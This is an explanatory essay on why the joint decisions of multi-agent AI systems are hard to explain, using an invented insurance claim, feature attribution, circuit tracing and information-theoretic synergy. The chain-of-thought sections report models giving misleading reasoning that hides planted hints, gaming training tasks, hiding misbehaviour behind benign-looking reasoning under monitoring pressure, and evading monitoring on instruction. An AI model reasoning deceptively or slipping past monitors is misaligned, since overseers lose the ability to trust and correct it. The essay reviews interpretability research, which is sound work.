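# Explaining the joint decisions of multi-agent AI systems

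## What counts as explaining an AI decision, for one agent and for several

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system did. Most of its methods deal with a single model. For example, when a network scores a loan application, the method identifies which parts of the application affected the score. Since about 2023, developers have also built systems in which several AI programs share a task, pass results to one another and reach an outcome together. Even a good explanation of what each program did may not explain that outcome.

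In an invented insurance claim, a storm crosses a town, a pipe cracks, and water ruins the carpets in a household's garage. The insurer uses three AI agents to handle the claim. The intake agent summarizes it as water damage in a garage on the night of a storm, reported nine days later. The cover agent compares the summary with the insurance contract, which covers storms and sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks, and returns "probably covered, cause unclear". The documents agent checks the photographs and the plumber's invoice and returns "genuine, but the invoice gives no date for the crack". The system refuses the claim.

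When the claimant asks why the claim was refused, the insurer can produce three true accounts, but none of them contains a reason to refuse. The deciding factor may have been the missing date, the unclear cause or the nine days, and the nine days may have mattered only because the cause was unclear. Nobody at the insurer knows, so they can't tell the household whether a dated invoice would have changed the outcome.

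Real insurers run systems roughly like this one. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which has handled claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. It uses seven agents: a planner, then agents for data security, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit. The audit agent summarizes all the agents' decisions, and a person decides whether to pay. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. According to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*, Suncorp was preparing five agents and also wanted a person to review rejected claims. The invented insurer has dropped this human review. Restoring it would help the household but wouldn't by itself answer the question. A handler with a summary of every agent's findings can overrule the system, but may know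 no better than the claimant what produced the recommendation. This hardly matters for a claim over spoiled food, because the handler can recheck the facts in minutes.

### Agents, policies and joint decisions

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve goals. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model is only one component of an agent, which *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (2026) writes as $\mathcal{A} = (M, S, A, \pi)$, where $M$ is the language model, $S$ is the agent's internal state, $A$ is the set of actions open to it, and $\pi$ is its policy, the rule that selects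 an action given the state.

The cover agent checks a contract, and its policy (in the AI sense, not the insurance sense) is whatever makes it return "cause unclear" for this contract and this summary. That policy is contained in the numbers of a trained network and in the instructions the insurer gave it, and nobody wrote it down as a rule.

A classifier gives one output for one input, $y = f(x)$, so an explanation only has to account for that single step. An agent acts in a loop. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe its behaviour as a trajectory, a chain of steps that ends in a final state. Each step $t$ before the end adds a triple $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$ of the agent's state, its action and what it observes afterwards. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, so the cover agent might look up the wrong clause at step 2, do everything after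 that correctly and still fail.

In practice, people work from the transcript, which is the record of one agent's run, including its inputs, reasoning text, messages, calls to tools such as a search or a database, and the results of those calls. A transcript contains less than a trajectory. Its reasoning text is the agent's own report, and as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, such reports can differ from what drove the behaviour.

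A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models one as a directed graph: each agent is a node, and the edges show which agent's output reaches which other agent. In round $t$, agent $i$ produces

$$y_i^{(t)} = f_i\big(x, \mathcal{C}_i^{(t)}, \theta_i\big),$$

where $x$ is the original query, $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's own parameters and $\mathcal{C}_i^{(t)}$ for its interaction context, which includes what its neighbours have produced. The context term is where the trouble starts. To explain the cover agent's output fully, one has to explain the summary it received, and if the agents exchange several rounds of messages, that summary may itself be a response to something the cover agent sent earlier.

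A joint decision is an outcome that depends on the actions of several agents and that no agent settled alone. The refusal qualifies if different findings from the cover agent or the documents agent could have led to payment, even if one agent issued the refusal.

Researchers use "agentic" inconsistently. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, reserve "agentic system" for several coordinated agents, while Chaduvula and colleagues also apply "agentic" to one agent working through many steps. A result about "agentic" explainability may therefore concern only a single agent.

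### Three ways of connecting agents, and the records they leave

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts systems of language agents into centralised, decentralised and hybrid ones. Treating pipelines as a separate category also helps when reconstructing a decision, because their records differ from those of the other types.

**An orchestrator with subordinates.** One agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Suppose the intake agent does this by sending questions to the cover agent and the documents agent, receiving their findings and writing the refusal. An investigator then has one transcript containing both the refusal and the material that went into it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) notes that explanations in such hierarchies can follow the chain of delegation, stating that a manager gave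 a task to a particular worker because some condition held. The orchestrator's transcript shows what the subordinates returned, but it may not show how they reached their findings.

In a **pipeline**, the agents work in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before. The intake agent passes its summary to the cover agent, which passes its finding to the documents agent, and the refusal comes out at the end. Each handover leaves one entry, so an investigator can compare each agent's input and output to see where a detail was lost. But the last agent may never have seen the household's letter. If the summary left out that a neighbour's pipe burst in the same storm, that fact won't appear in any later transcript.

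**Peers that message one another.** The transcripts may contain no single entry that is the decision. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes an arrangement in which agents with narrow roles revise their scores over three rounds and none of them makes the final decision. A rule turns the last scores into a result, but by then each agent has already adjusted its scores in response to the others'. Even a complete log can leave the reader to work out which message changed which agent's scores.

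Agents can also coordinate with no manager and few messages by working on a shared object. *Emergent Coordination* discusses a pressure-field design, in which a score called pressure marks the regions that need attention and agents propose changes to lower it. The record shows which region had high pressure and how much a change reduced it, but not why the agent chose that change over another. The paper calls the method "mechanistically transparent but causally opaque" and recommends keeping hierarchies wherever people are owed a justification, which would include refused insurance claims.

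All of this assumes that someone kept records. According to Zhu and colleagues, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths, intermediate states or exchanges between agents, and this is one of the field's basic problems. Suncorp appears to be an exception. It says it sends the traces of all agents and workflows in its claims process to one central platform in real time. Money and engineering can solve the problem of missing logs. It is harder to fix the problem when an insurer has every message on file and still can't explain the decision to the household.

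### Two meanings of "global"

People often describe that harder case by saying that multi-agent systems lack a "global explanation", but the phrase is ambiguous and causes confusion.

In explainable AI, a global explanation usually describes a model's general behaviour, while a local explanation describes its behaviour in a single case. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) draws this distinction and counts the process by which the model generates its output as part of a global explanation. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, gives a local explanation. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the output changes on average as one input changes, gives a global one.

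Zhu and colleagues mean something else when they write that traditional interpretability is "local and model-centric" while the reasoning of agentic systems is "global, system-centric". For them the contrast is between a part and the whole group. A partial dependence plot of the cover agent is thus global in the older sense and local in theirs. The two distinctions cross, and the claim example fills all four cells:

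| | This one claim | Claims in general |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Why the cover agent returned "cause unclear" for this household | How the cover agent treats water claims: for instance, it returns "cause unclear" whenever a summary mentions both a storm and a pipe |
| **The group** | Why the system refused this claim instead of paying it | Which combinations of findings lead to refusal: for instance, the system pays claims with one reservation and refuses most claims with three |

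Agent-level explanations belong in the upper row and system-level explanations in the lower row. When people complain that nobody can give a global explanation of a joint decision, they are missing a system-level explanation, mostly the kind in the lower left cell.

Answering the question in one cell of the table doesn't answer the question in the cell next to it. The insurer could run ten thousand old claims through its system, learn exactly how often three reservations lead to refusal, and still not know whether they did so in this case. Chaduvula and colleagues had the same problem with single agents. They found that losing track of the state of a task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, which helps fill in the right-hand column. But to find out what went wrong in a particular run, they had to check that run's log against a list of behavioural rules.

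Even the upper row omits the step from explaining a model to explaining an agent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that people usually interact with AI systems rather than bare models. An explanation of the network inside the cover agent may therefore not fully explain the agent, which also has memory and tools.

### What an explanation is for, and who asks

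A "why" question usually implies a contrast with some alternative. The household wants to know why the insurer refused rather than paid. A claims handler may wonder why the system refused rather than asked for a dated invoice, and the answer to that could be quite different: perhaps no agent had the option of asking. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues include this contrast in their account of what an explanation should do, which is to help an observer understand why the system reached this outcome and not other possible ones. The contrast can also concern several agents at once. Kraus (2023) gives the example of asking why agents 1 and 2 removed an obstacle and did not fight a fire. An answer that covers only agent 1 is incomplete, since removing the obstacle may have required both agents.

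Explanations have several uses besides contrast. Engineers want to repair the system, so they need a cause that they can change. Supervisors want to predict the system's future decisions and may care little about the one being explained. A court or an ombudsman wants to know whom to blame, so it needs to identify a person or firm that could have acted otherwise. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish four human audiences: those who apply the decisions, those affected by them, regulators, and the people who build the system. Suncorp found similar differences within the company: executives want programme metrics, the safety team wants to know whether controls work, business users want to see why a claim went the way it did, and engineers want nearly everything. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that US state regulators are piloting a tool across 12 states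 to assess how insurers use AI in claims and elsewhere.

Because explanations serve so many purposes, researchers don't agree on what makes one good. Zhu and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and they explicitly rank this above accuracy about a model's internals. Woodgate and colleagues also ask whether an explanation improves the observer's inferences, but they add that the information must be truthful. The household has reason to side with Woodgate, because a letter that blames the missing date might satisfy them completely and still be false.

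An early paper on the subject, *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), set user satisfaction as the goal of explanation. It argued that explanations in multi-agent settings must account for the preferences of several parties, and for fairness, envy and privacy among them. In its main example, an app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride takes 30 minutes, costs Bob $25 and drops Alice first. The app could tell Bob that Alice's stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that the reverse order would add 15 minutes to hers, or that she teaches at 8 am and would be late. Mentioning her teaching job might persuade Bob best, but it would also reveal to a stranger where Alice will be that morning.

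In the taxi case, unlike the insurance claim, a single program decides, and the "agents" include the people whose wishes it has to balance. Two of Kraus and colleagues' points still apply to groups of programs that decide together. First, the explainer must choose what to reveal about the other parties. For example, if the documents agent is strict about dates because of a run of forged invoices, the insurer may not want to tell claimants that. Second, as the number of agents grows, there is more true but irrelevant detail to search through for the relevant part.

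### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic case about joint decisions depends on four premises, and someone can accept some of them without the others. For example, they can agree that explanations of individual agents don't combine into an explanation of the group, but still think a better method would explain it. They can also think that a decision is simple but arrives too fast for anyone to check.

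1. Accounts of one model are partial. They name some of the causes of what it did and leave others out.
2. Such accounts do not combine. All three of the insurer's accounts can be true, and together they still fail to explain the refusal. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, defend this premise, as do Zhu and colleagues, in both cases by argument and example rather than by measurement.
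3. The combined logic can exceed human comprehension. With every message on file and unlimited time, a person might still be unable to follow why the group decided as it did.
4. The combined logic can outrun human oversight. Groups of agents can decide faster, and more often, than people can review what they decide.

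## How far a single model can be explained

Explanations of a single model are incomplete, and what they leave out depends on the method. Researchers can change a model's inputs and observe how the output changes, trace the computation inside the network, or read the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. The written reasoning is sometimes false, which is a worse fault than being incomplete.

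### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it affected one particular output. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. As Zhu and colleagues explain, both treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model.

Suppose the cover agent in the invented insurance claim consults a small scoring model, which puts the chance of a slow leak at 70%. LIME makes many altered copies of the claim, such as one with a prompt report and one with a known cause, and runs the scoring model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results,

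$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if a copy keeps fact $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. In its basic form, LIME picks the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the scoring model's real output and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original claim $x$. The weights are the explanation. A large weight on the delay means that, among claims much like this one, the delay raised the score a lot.

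The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a 2022 panel at which Boris Babic of the University of Toronto criticised this procedure. He compared it to a court clerk explaining that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The comparison is a little unfair, since LIME does rerun the model with details like the shirt changed. Babic also objected that the fitted formula is not unique, and that new data can shift the model's behaviour enough to produce a different one. These objections are harder to answer. On the same panel, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University made the related point that a snapshot of one small patch of a mountain can look flat.

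SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Here the contributors are the inputs to one model. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has the real values of the inputs in $S$ and typical values for the rest. In words, SHAP averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With two facts there are only two orders, so the sum is easy to do by hand. Here are two invented scoring models that agree about the household:

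| Facts in the claim | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear cause only | 20% | 45% |
| Nine-day delay only | 10% | 35% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

In model A, the unclear cause adds 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second. SHAP averages these to 35 and gives the delay 25. Model B gets the same shares, although its two facts simply add up, while in A the delay matters only when the cause is unclear. If the household had reported the damage at once, A's score would have dropped to 20% and B's only to 45%. SHAP's two numbers are correct for both models, but the household can't use them to work out which drop would have happened.

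Extended versions of SHAP also report how pairs of inputs interact. The number of subsets of inputs doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. In practice, software therefore estimates each input's share of the output from a sample of subsets. Even a full table of inputs and outputs would not show how the network computed the outputs from the inputs.

### Tracing the computation

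Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse engineer what happens between a model's input and its output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them contribute to several unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of the AI company Anthropic, by using a second network that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million "features". These are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the result a "replacement model".

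The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly one feature drives another. They remove the weak parts, group related features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by suppressing those features in the original model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph of its computation has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step was real. But the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the explanation that the model worked out the state first is true but incomplete. The researchers found several parallel paths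 like these in almost every prompt they investigated.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of what they missed is in each graph's error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. A graph might therefore show that "storm" affected the cover agent's answer but not why the model attended to that word.

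The figure of a quarter is the researchers' rough estimate for one method and one model from 2024, so it shouldn't be read as a limit on the field. Their warning about safety audits matters more. They would consider an audit of this kind that found no deception only weak evidence that there was none.

A newer method drops the attempt to draw the whole path. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the network's internal state partway through a calculation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, then or later. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, the researchers compute

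$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$, and the derivative measures how a small change to that state would alter the final layer's state at the same or a later position $t'$. $J_\ell$ is the average of this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives the list.

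When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the words read from its internal states included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a model that had learned to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". These words alone don't show what causes a model's behaviour, so the researchers also altered the states, which sometimes changed the behaviour. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the basic version of the method covers only concepts that fit in a single token (a word or part of one).

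What the lens showed about models may remain useful even if the lens itself is replaced. Most of a model's features lie outside the states that the lens can read. When the readable states were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. If this result holds up, a model can put only a small part of its computation into words, but that part carries out much of its deliberate reasoning.

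### Reading what the model wrote

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Anyone with the transcript can read it without special tools or access to the model's internals, and many people treat it as the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being a true record of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

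Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Barez and colleagues break it into four requirements. Each written step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something unstated, and the text must mention every critical factor. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but are less strict about this because a model may really have reasoned badly. They don't require the text to describe every internal calculation.

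The usual way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. According to Barez and colleagues, Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding an answer to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and asking the model to justify its choice. The models usually picked the planted answer, often when they would have picked another without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rest of the time, they argued for the planted answer without mentioning the hint.

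These percentages depend heavily on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models with public weights and 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Only 11.8% of these cases had no acknowledgment of the hint at all. In 55.4%, the models acknowledged it in their thinking text but not in the answer a user would see. An insurer that stored only its agents' final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments.

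Lindsey and colleagues traced one unfaithful explanation inside the network. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but internally it had started from 4 and worked back to the 0.8 that would lead there. Its written reasoning therefore gives readers a false cause, which is worse than omitting one. When the same model explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do, but left out that it had also used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Barez and colleagues class this kind of omission as "lossy, not false". That description fits the addition case but is too generous for the trigonometry one.

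Asking the model to check its own text doesn't clearly help. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected answers in which a model had taken an illogical shortcut, and had the same model grade the steps in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 confirmed cases, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions. The result is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

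Barez and colleagues trace much of the problem to the architecture. A language model computes along many paths at once, while a text can only present one step after another. In their example, a chain of thought for the square root of 144 included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12, presumably because another path also produced the answer.

The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall, but still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

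Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can run text through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Outside experts were more worried about later models, fearing that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### When a partial account is enough

Explanations with these gaps are still useful for many purposes. Someone scanning transcripts for sabotage needs only one incriminating sentence. Barez and colleagues accept this, and cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought exposed models that were gaming their training tasks. On hard problems, the text may also be part of the computation. A model that can't solve a task without writing down intermediate steps would also have to write them down for a harmful plan of the same difficulty. But this protection is fragile.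 When developers built the monitoring of that text into the training reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

Engineers can also learn a lot from partial accounts because they can test them. If SHAP attributes a result to the delay, they can change the delay and check whether the result changes. For a single agent, a question like the household's may not need interpretability at all. To find out whether a date on the plumber's invoice would have changed the documents agent's finding, the insurer can add the date and rerun the agent, several times if its output varies.

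Doshi-Velez and Babic go further, arguing that people overvalue mechanistic explanations. Patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, because regulators have checked them. That is a good answer to whether people should trust the cover agent in general, but it doesn't tell a household why its own claim failed.

### Where an account of one agent stops

In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) examined chains of thought in a working pipeline of agents, each with its own language model. They built the pipeline to guide factory technicians and tested it on toy vehicles in place of machinery. They compared three ordinary models with versions trained to write out their reasoning. Human reviewers and a language model scored the answers from −1 (dangerous) to 1 (correct).

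The reasoning versions gave significantly worse answers. Scores for the reasoning text were only weakly related to scores for the answers, and the text was often incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong. Manuvinakurike and colleagues conclude that such text doesn't help end users understand the system. That conclusion goes beyond their experiment, which ran offline and measured the quality of the text rather than how well technicians understood the system. The models were also small, even for early 2025.

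One of the researchers' examples is more convincing than the averages. Asked what the toy truck's dump box is connected to, the system answers the motor and the clutch, but the toy has no clutch. The chain of thought shows where the answer went wrong, as it drifts from the toy's instructions to what a dump box "typically" is in a real machine, but it doesn't show why. The researchers guess that the model may have fallen back on the more familiar kind of truck, or that the agent that retrieves documents may have had trouble fitting the instructions into the available space. If the second guess is right, the fault lies with a different agent, and even a faithful chain of thought from the answering agent might not reveal it.

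Suppose that every method in this section worked perfectly on the cover agent. The explanation would then meet the standard of Barez and colleagues by identifying every factor that mattered to "probably covered, cause unclear" and correctly describing how those factors combined. It would include the contract clause, the insurer's instructions, anything the agent drew from memory or tools, its internal steps and any randomness. It would also specify what the agent would have returned if any of these had been different.

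The account would also include the intake agent's summary, word for word, but only as a given. Suppose the summary left out the neighbour's burst pipe. A reader could learn from the account that the cover agent would have returned "covered" if the summary had mentioned the pipe, but not why the summary left it out or what the rest of the system did with "cause unclear".

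## Why explanations of each agent do not add up to an explanation of the group

The insurer could have a complete account of this kind for every agent and still be unable to explain the refusal, because the reason might lie in how the agents' outputs combined. This can happen even in a system small enough to inspect in full.

### Two flags

A simplified version of the insurer's system has only two agents, which never exchange messages. The cover agent flags a claim when it finds that the contract may not cover the damage, and the documents agent flags a claim when it finds possible problems with the papers. The system pays the claim if neither agent flags it, refuses it if both do, and holds it for a person to check if only one does. Over many claims, each agent flags half of them, independently of the other.

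| Cover agent's flag | Documents agent's flag | Probability | Does the system hold the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | 1/4 | No |
| Down | Up | 1/4 | Yes |
| Up | Down | 1/4 | Yes |
| Up | Up | 1/4 | No |

Someone who asks why the system held a claim, and learns only that the cover agent raised its flag, is no further on. The system holds half of the claims with that flag up and half of the claims with it down. Information theory expresses this as mutual information,

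$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after learning $X$. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin. The hold starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning either flag alone leaves that bit untouched, so each flag carries $1 - 1 = 0$ bits about the hold. Learning both removes it, so the pair carries $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

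A perfect account of the cover agent doesn't change this, because everything in it affects the hold only through the flag.

The zero depends on both the rule and the fair coins. If the rule stayed the same but the documents agent raised its flag for only one claim in ten, a raised cover flag would usually mean a hold. The cover agent's flag would then carry about 0.53 bits, and an explanation that mentioned only the cover agent would be right most of the time.

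### Measuring what only the group carries

Synergy is information about an outcome that is present in several agents taken together and in none of them alone. In the two-flag case all the information is synergy. Real groups mix it with other kinds, and Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate them, which they called partial information decomposition. For two sources it reads

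$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information ($\text{Red}$) is available from either source. For example, both of the insurer's agents might read in the summary that the household waited nine days. Unique information ($\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$) is available from only one source, such as a missing date that only the documents agent could notice. Synergy ($\text{Syn}$) is the remaining information, which is available only from both sources together.

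Mutual information gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so one of them needs a separate definition. A common choice is to define redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources carry alone. The choice makes no difference for the flags, because neither flag carries any information alone. The redundant and unique parts must therefore be zero, and the synergy must be 1 bit.

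In other cases the choice matters a great deal. If a log entry that lists both flags replaces the hold, each flag carries 1 bit about the entry. The common definition and Williams and Beer's own measure both count this as 1 bit of redundancy, although the flags are independent, and so have to add 1 bit of synergy to bring the total to 2. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and offers a geometric alternative. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend the general approach but accept that some of the properties people want from a measure are incompatible, so no measure is best for every purpose. They also note that the number of terms grows so fast that nobody can compute the full decomposition for six or more variables. Researchers instead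 look at pairs or triplets, or at a single summary score.

### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the sum swings from one side of the target to the other, so the group does better if its members behave differently from one another.

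Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave agents only the rules. The second added a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added both a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of his tests takes every pair of agents and estimates the synergy between their current guesses about the pair's next guesses. Another looks at the whole group:

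$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$ strayed from an equal share of the target. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the ten separate contributions do when their information is added up. The score is conservative in one respect. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so $S$ can be negative even when there is synergy.

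The pair test has the opposite weakness. Its target is a list of two values, like the log entry above, and it uses Williams and Beer's measure. Two agents that ignored each other could therefore get a positive raw score, as long as each one's next guess depended on its own last guess. Because raw scores aren't evidence on their own, Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled data, including shuffles that keep each agent's own pattern over time but break its alignment with the others.

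On average, both tests found synergy under all three sets of instructions. The evidence for individual groups was much weaker. Only about 3.5% of them passed the whole-group test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, and the result became highly significant only when Riedl pooled the groups. Three of the four other models he tried gave similar results, while groups using the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to get out of the swings.

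When agents were instructed to think about others, the current guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error, but without that instruction they were almost no help. The three guesses together predicted the error no better than the best two of them, so Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs, rather than a more complex pattern, kept these groups stable. The instruction didn't significantly change how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with both did better.

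The experiment is reasonable evidence that adding up what is known about separate agents can miss something about a group of language models, but it covers only one game. Riedl also warns that tests on pairs necessarily miss synergy among larger sets. Riedl and Rosas add that the theory doesn't determine what to count as a part, which outcome to measure or over what period. A synergy score can indicate that studying the agents one at a time will fail, but it doesn't describe the combination that produced the result.

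### Each flag was pivotal

A good objection to this argument is that bits are averages over many claims, while the household asks about one. Suppose the cover agent raised its flag and the documents agent didn't. If either flag alone had been different, the system wouldn't have held the claim, so both flags were pivotal. The insurer can find this out with two reruns and give the household a true and useful answer about its own claim, even though "zero bits" is correct for claims in general.

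The household can't learn from that answer how a doubt about cover affects the decision. Such a doubt turns a payment into a hold if the documents flag is down, and a hold into a refusal if the flag is up. Predicting either effect requires knowing the rule. Two reruns reveal only part of it, though with two flags anyone can try all four combinations.

Pivotal causes can also be missing altogether. Suppose ten agents vote on a claim, seven vote to refuse, and a simple majority decides. Changing any one vote leaves six for refusal, so the claim still fails. No vote was pivotal, though the seven together plainly produced the result. (Votes can also leave a group with a conclusion that conflicts with its own majority views on the premises.)

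Communication between agents adds a further difficulty. To test whether the cover agent's message mattered, the insurer can change it and either keep the documents agent's original reply or let that agent reply again. These two counterfactuals can lead to different conclusions.

Given the objection, the claim should be narrower: accounts of agents don't combine by themselves. They combine well if someone also supplies the rule that turned the outputs into the outcome and a record of which output reached which agent. For the flags, two accounts and a three-part rule fully explain every hold. The insurer in the original example has the three accounts but no such rule, because nobody wrote one.

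### Explanations that don't fit together

Even with good records, engineers may struggle to combine the explanations of each agent. Say they want to know why the system refused a claim that it should have paid. They have a map of which pixels in the photographs influenced the documents agent, a list of which words in the contract the cover agent attended to, and a log of searches and database calls for everything else. Zhu and colleagues point out that explanations in such different forms can't be compared or added. The engineers have no way to convert a patch of pixels into a database call, so they can't say which did more to cause the refusal.

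Errors also surface late. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a system misperceives something at step $t$. The mistake constrains the reasoning at $t+2$, influences the choice of a tool at $t+4$ and makes the run fail at $t+7$. In the case of the claim, the documents agent might mistake a shadow on the pipe for old corrosion at $t$. The cover agent would then consider only slow leaks at $t+2$ and look up the exclusion for them at $t+4$, and the system would refuse the claim at $t+7$. An explanation of the last step would be accurate and would even make the refusal look correct, since the contract does exclude slow leaks. The step that needs attention happened seven steps earlier, and nothing marked it as important at the time.

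A busy insurer also handles many claims at once. When the runs overlap, one failure can leave engineers with thousands of explanations, each covering a single step. They then have to work out which claim failed, and whether an agent made a bad decision or the system ran short of computing resources.

Zhu and colleagues make a related case against SHAP. When SHAP is applied to the parts of a system instead of the inputs to a model, it needs a result for each subset of parts. Without the intake agent, the other two have nothing to read, so many subsets produce no meaningful result. This is a strong argument against deleting agents, but a weaker one against replacing an agent with a stand-in, such as a program that forwards the household's letter without summarising it. Raza and colleagues object instead that LIME misses dependencies between agents and that SHAP scores are hard to combine when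 each agent works from a different context.

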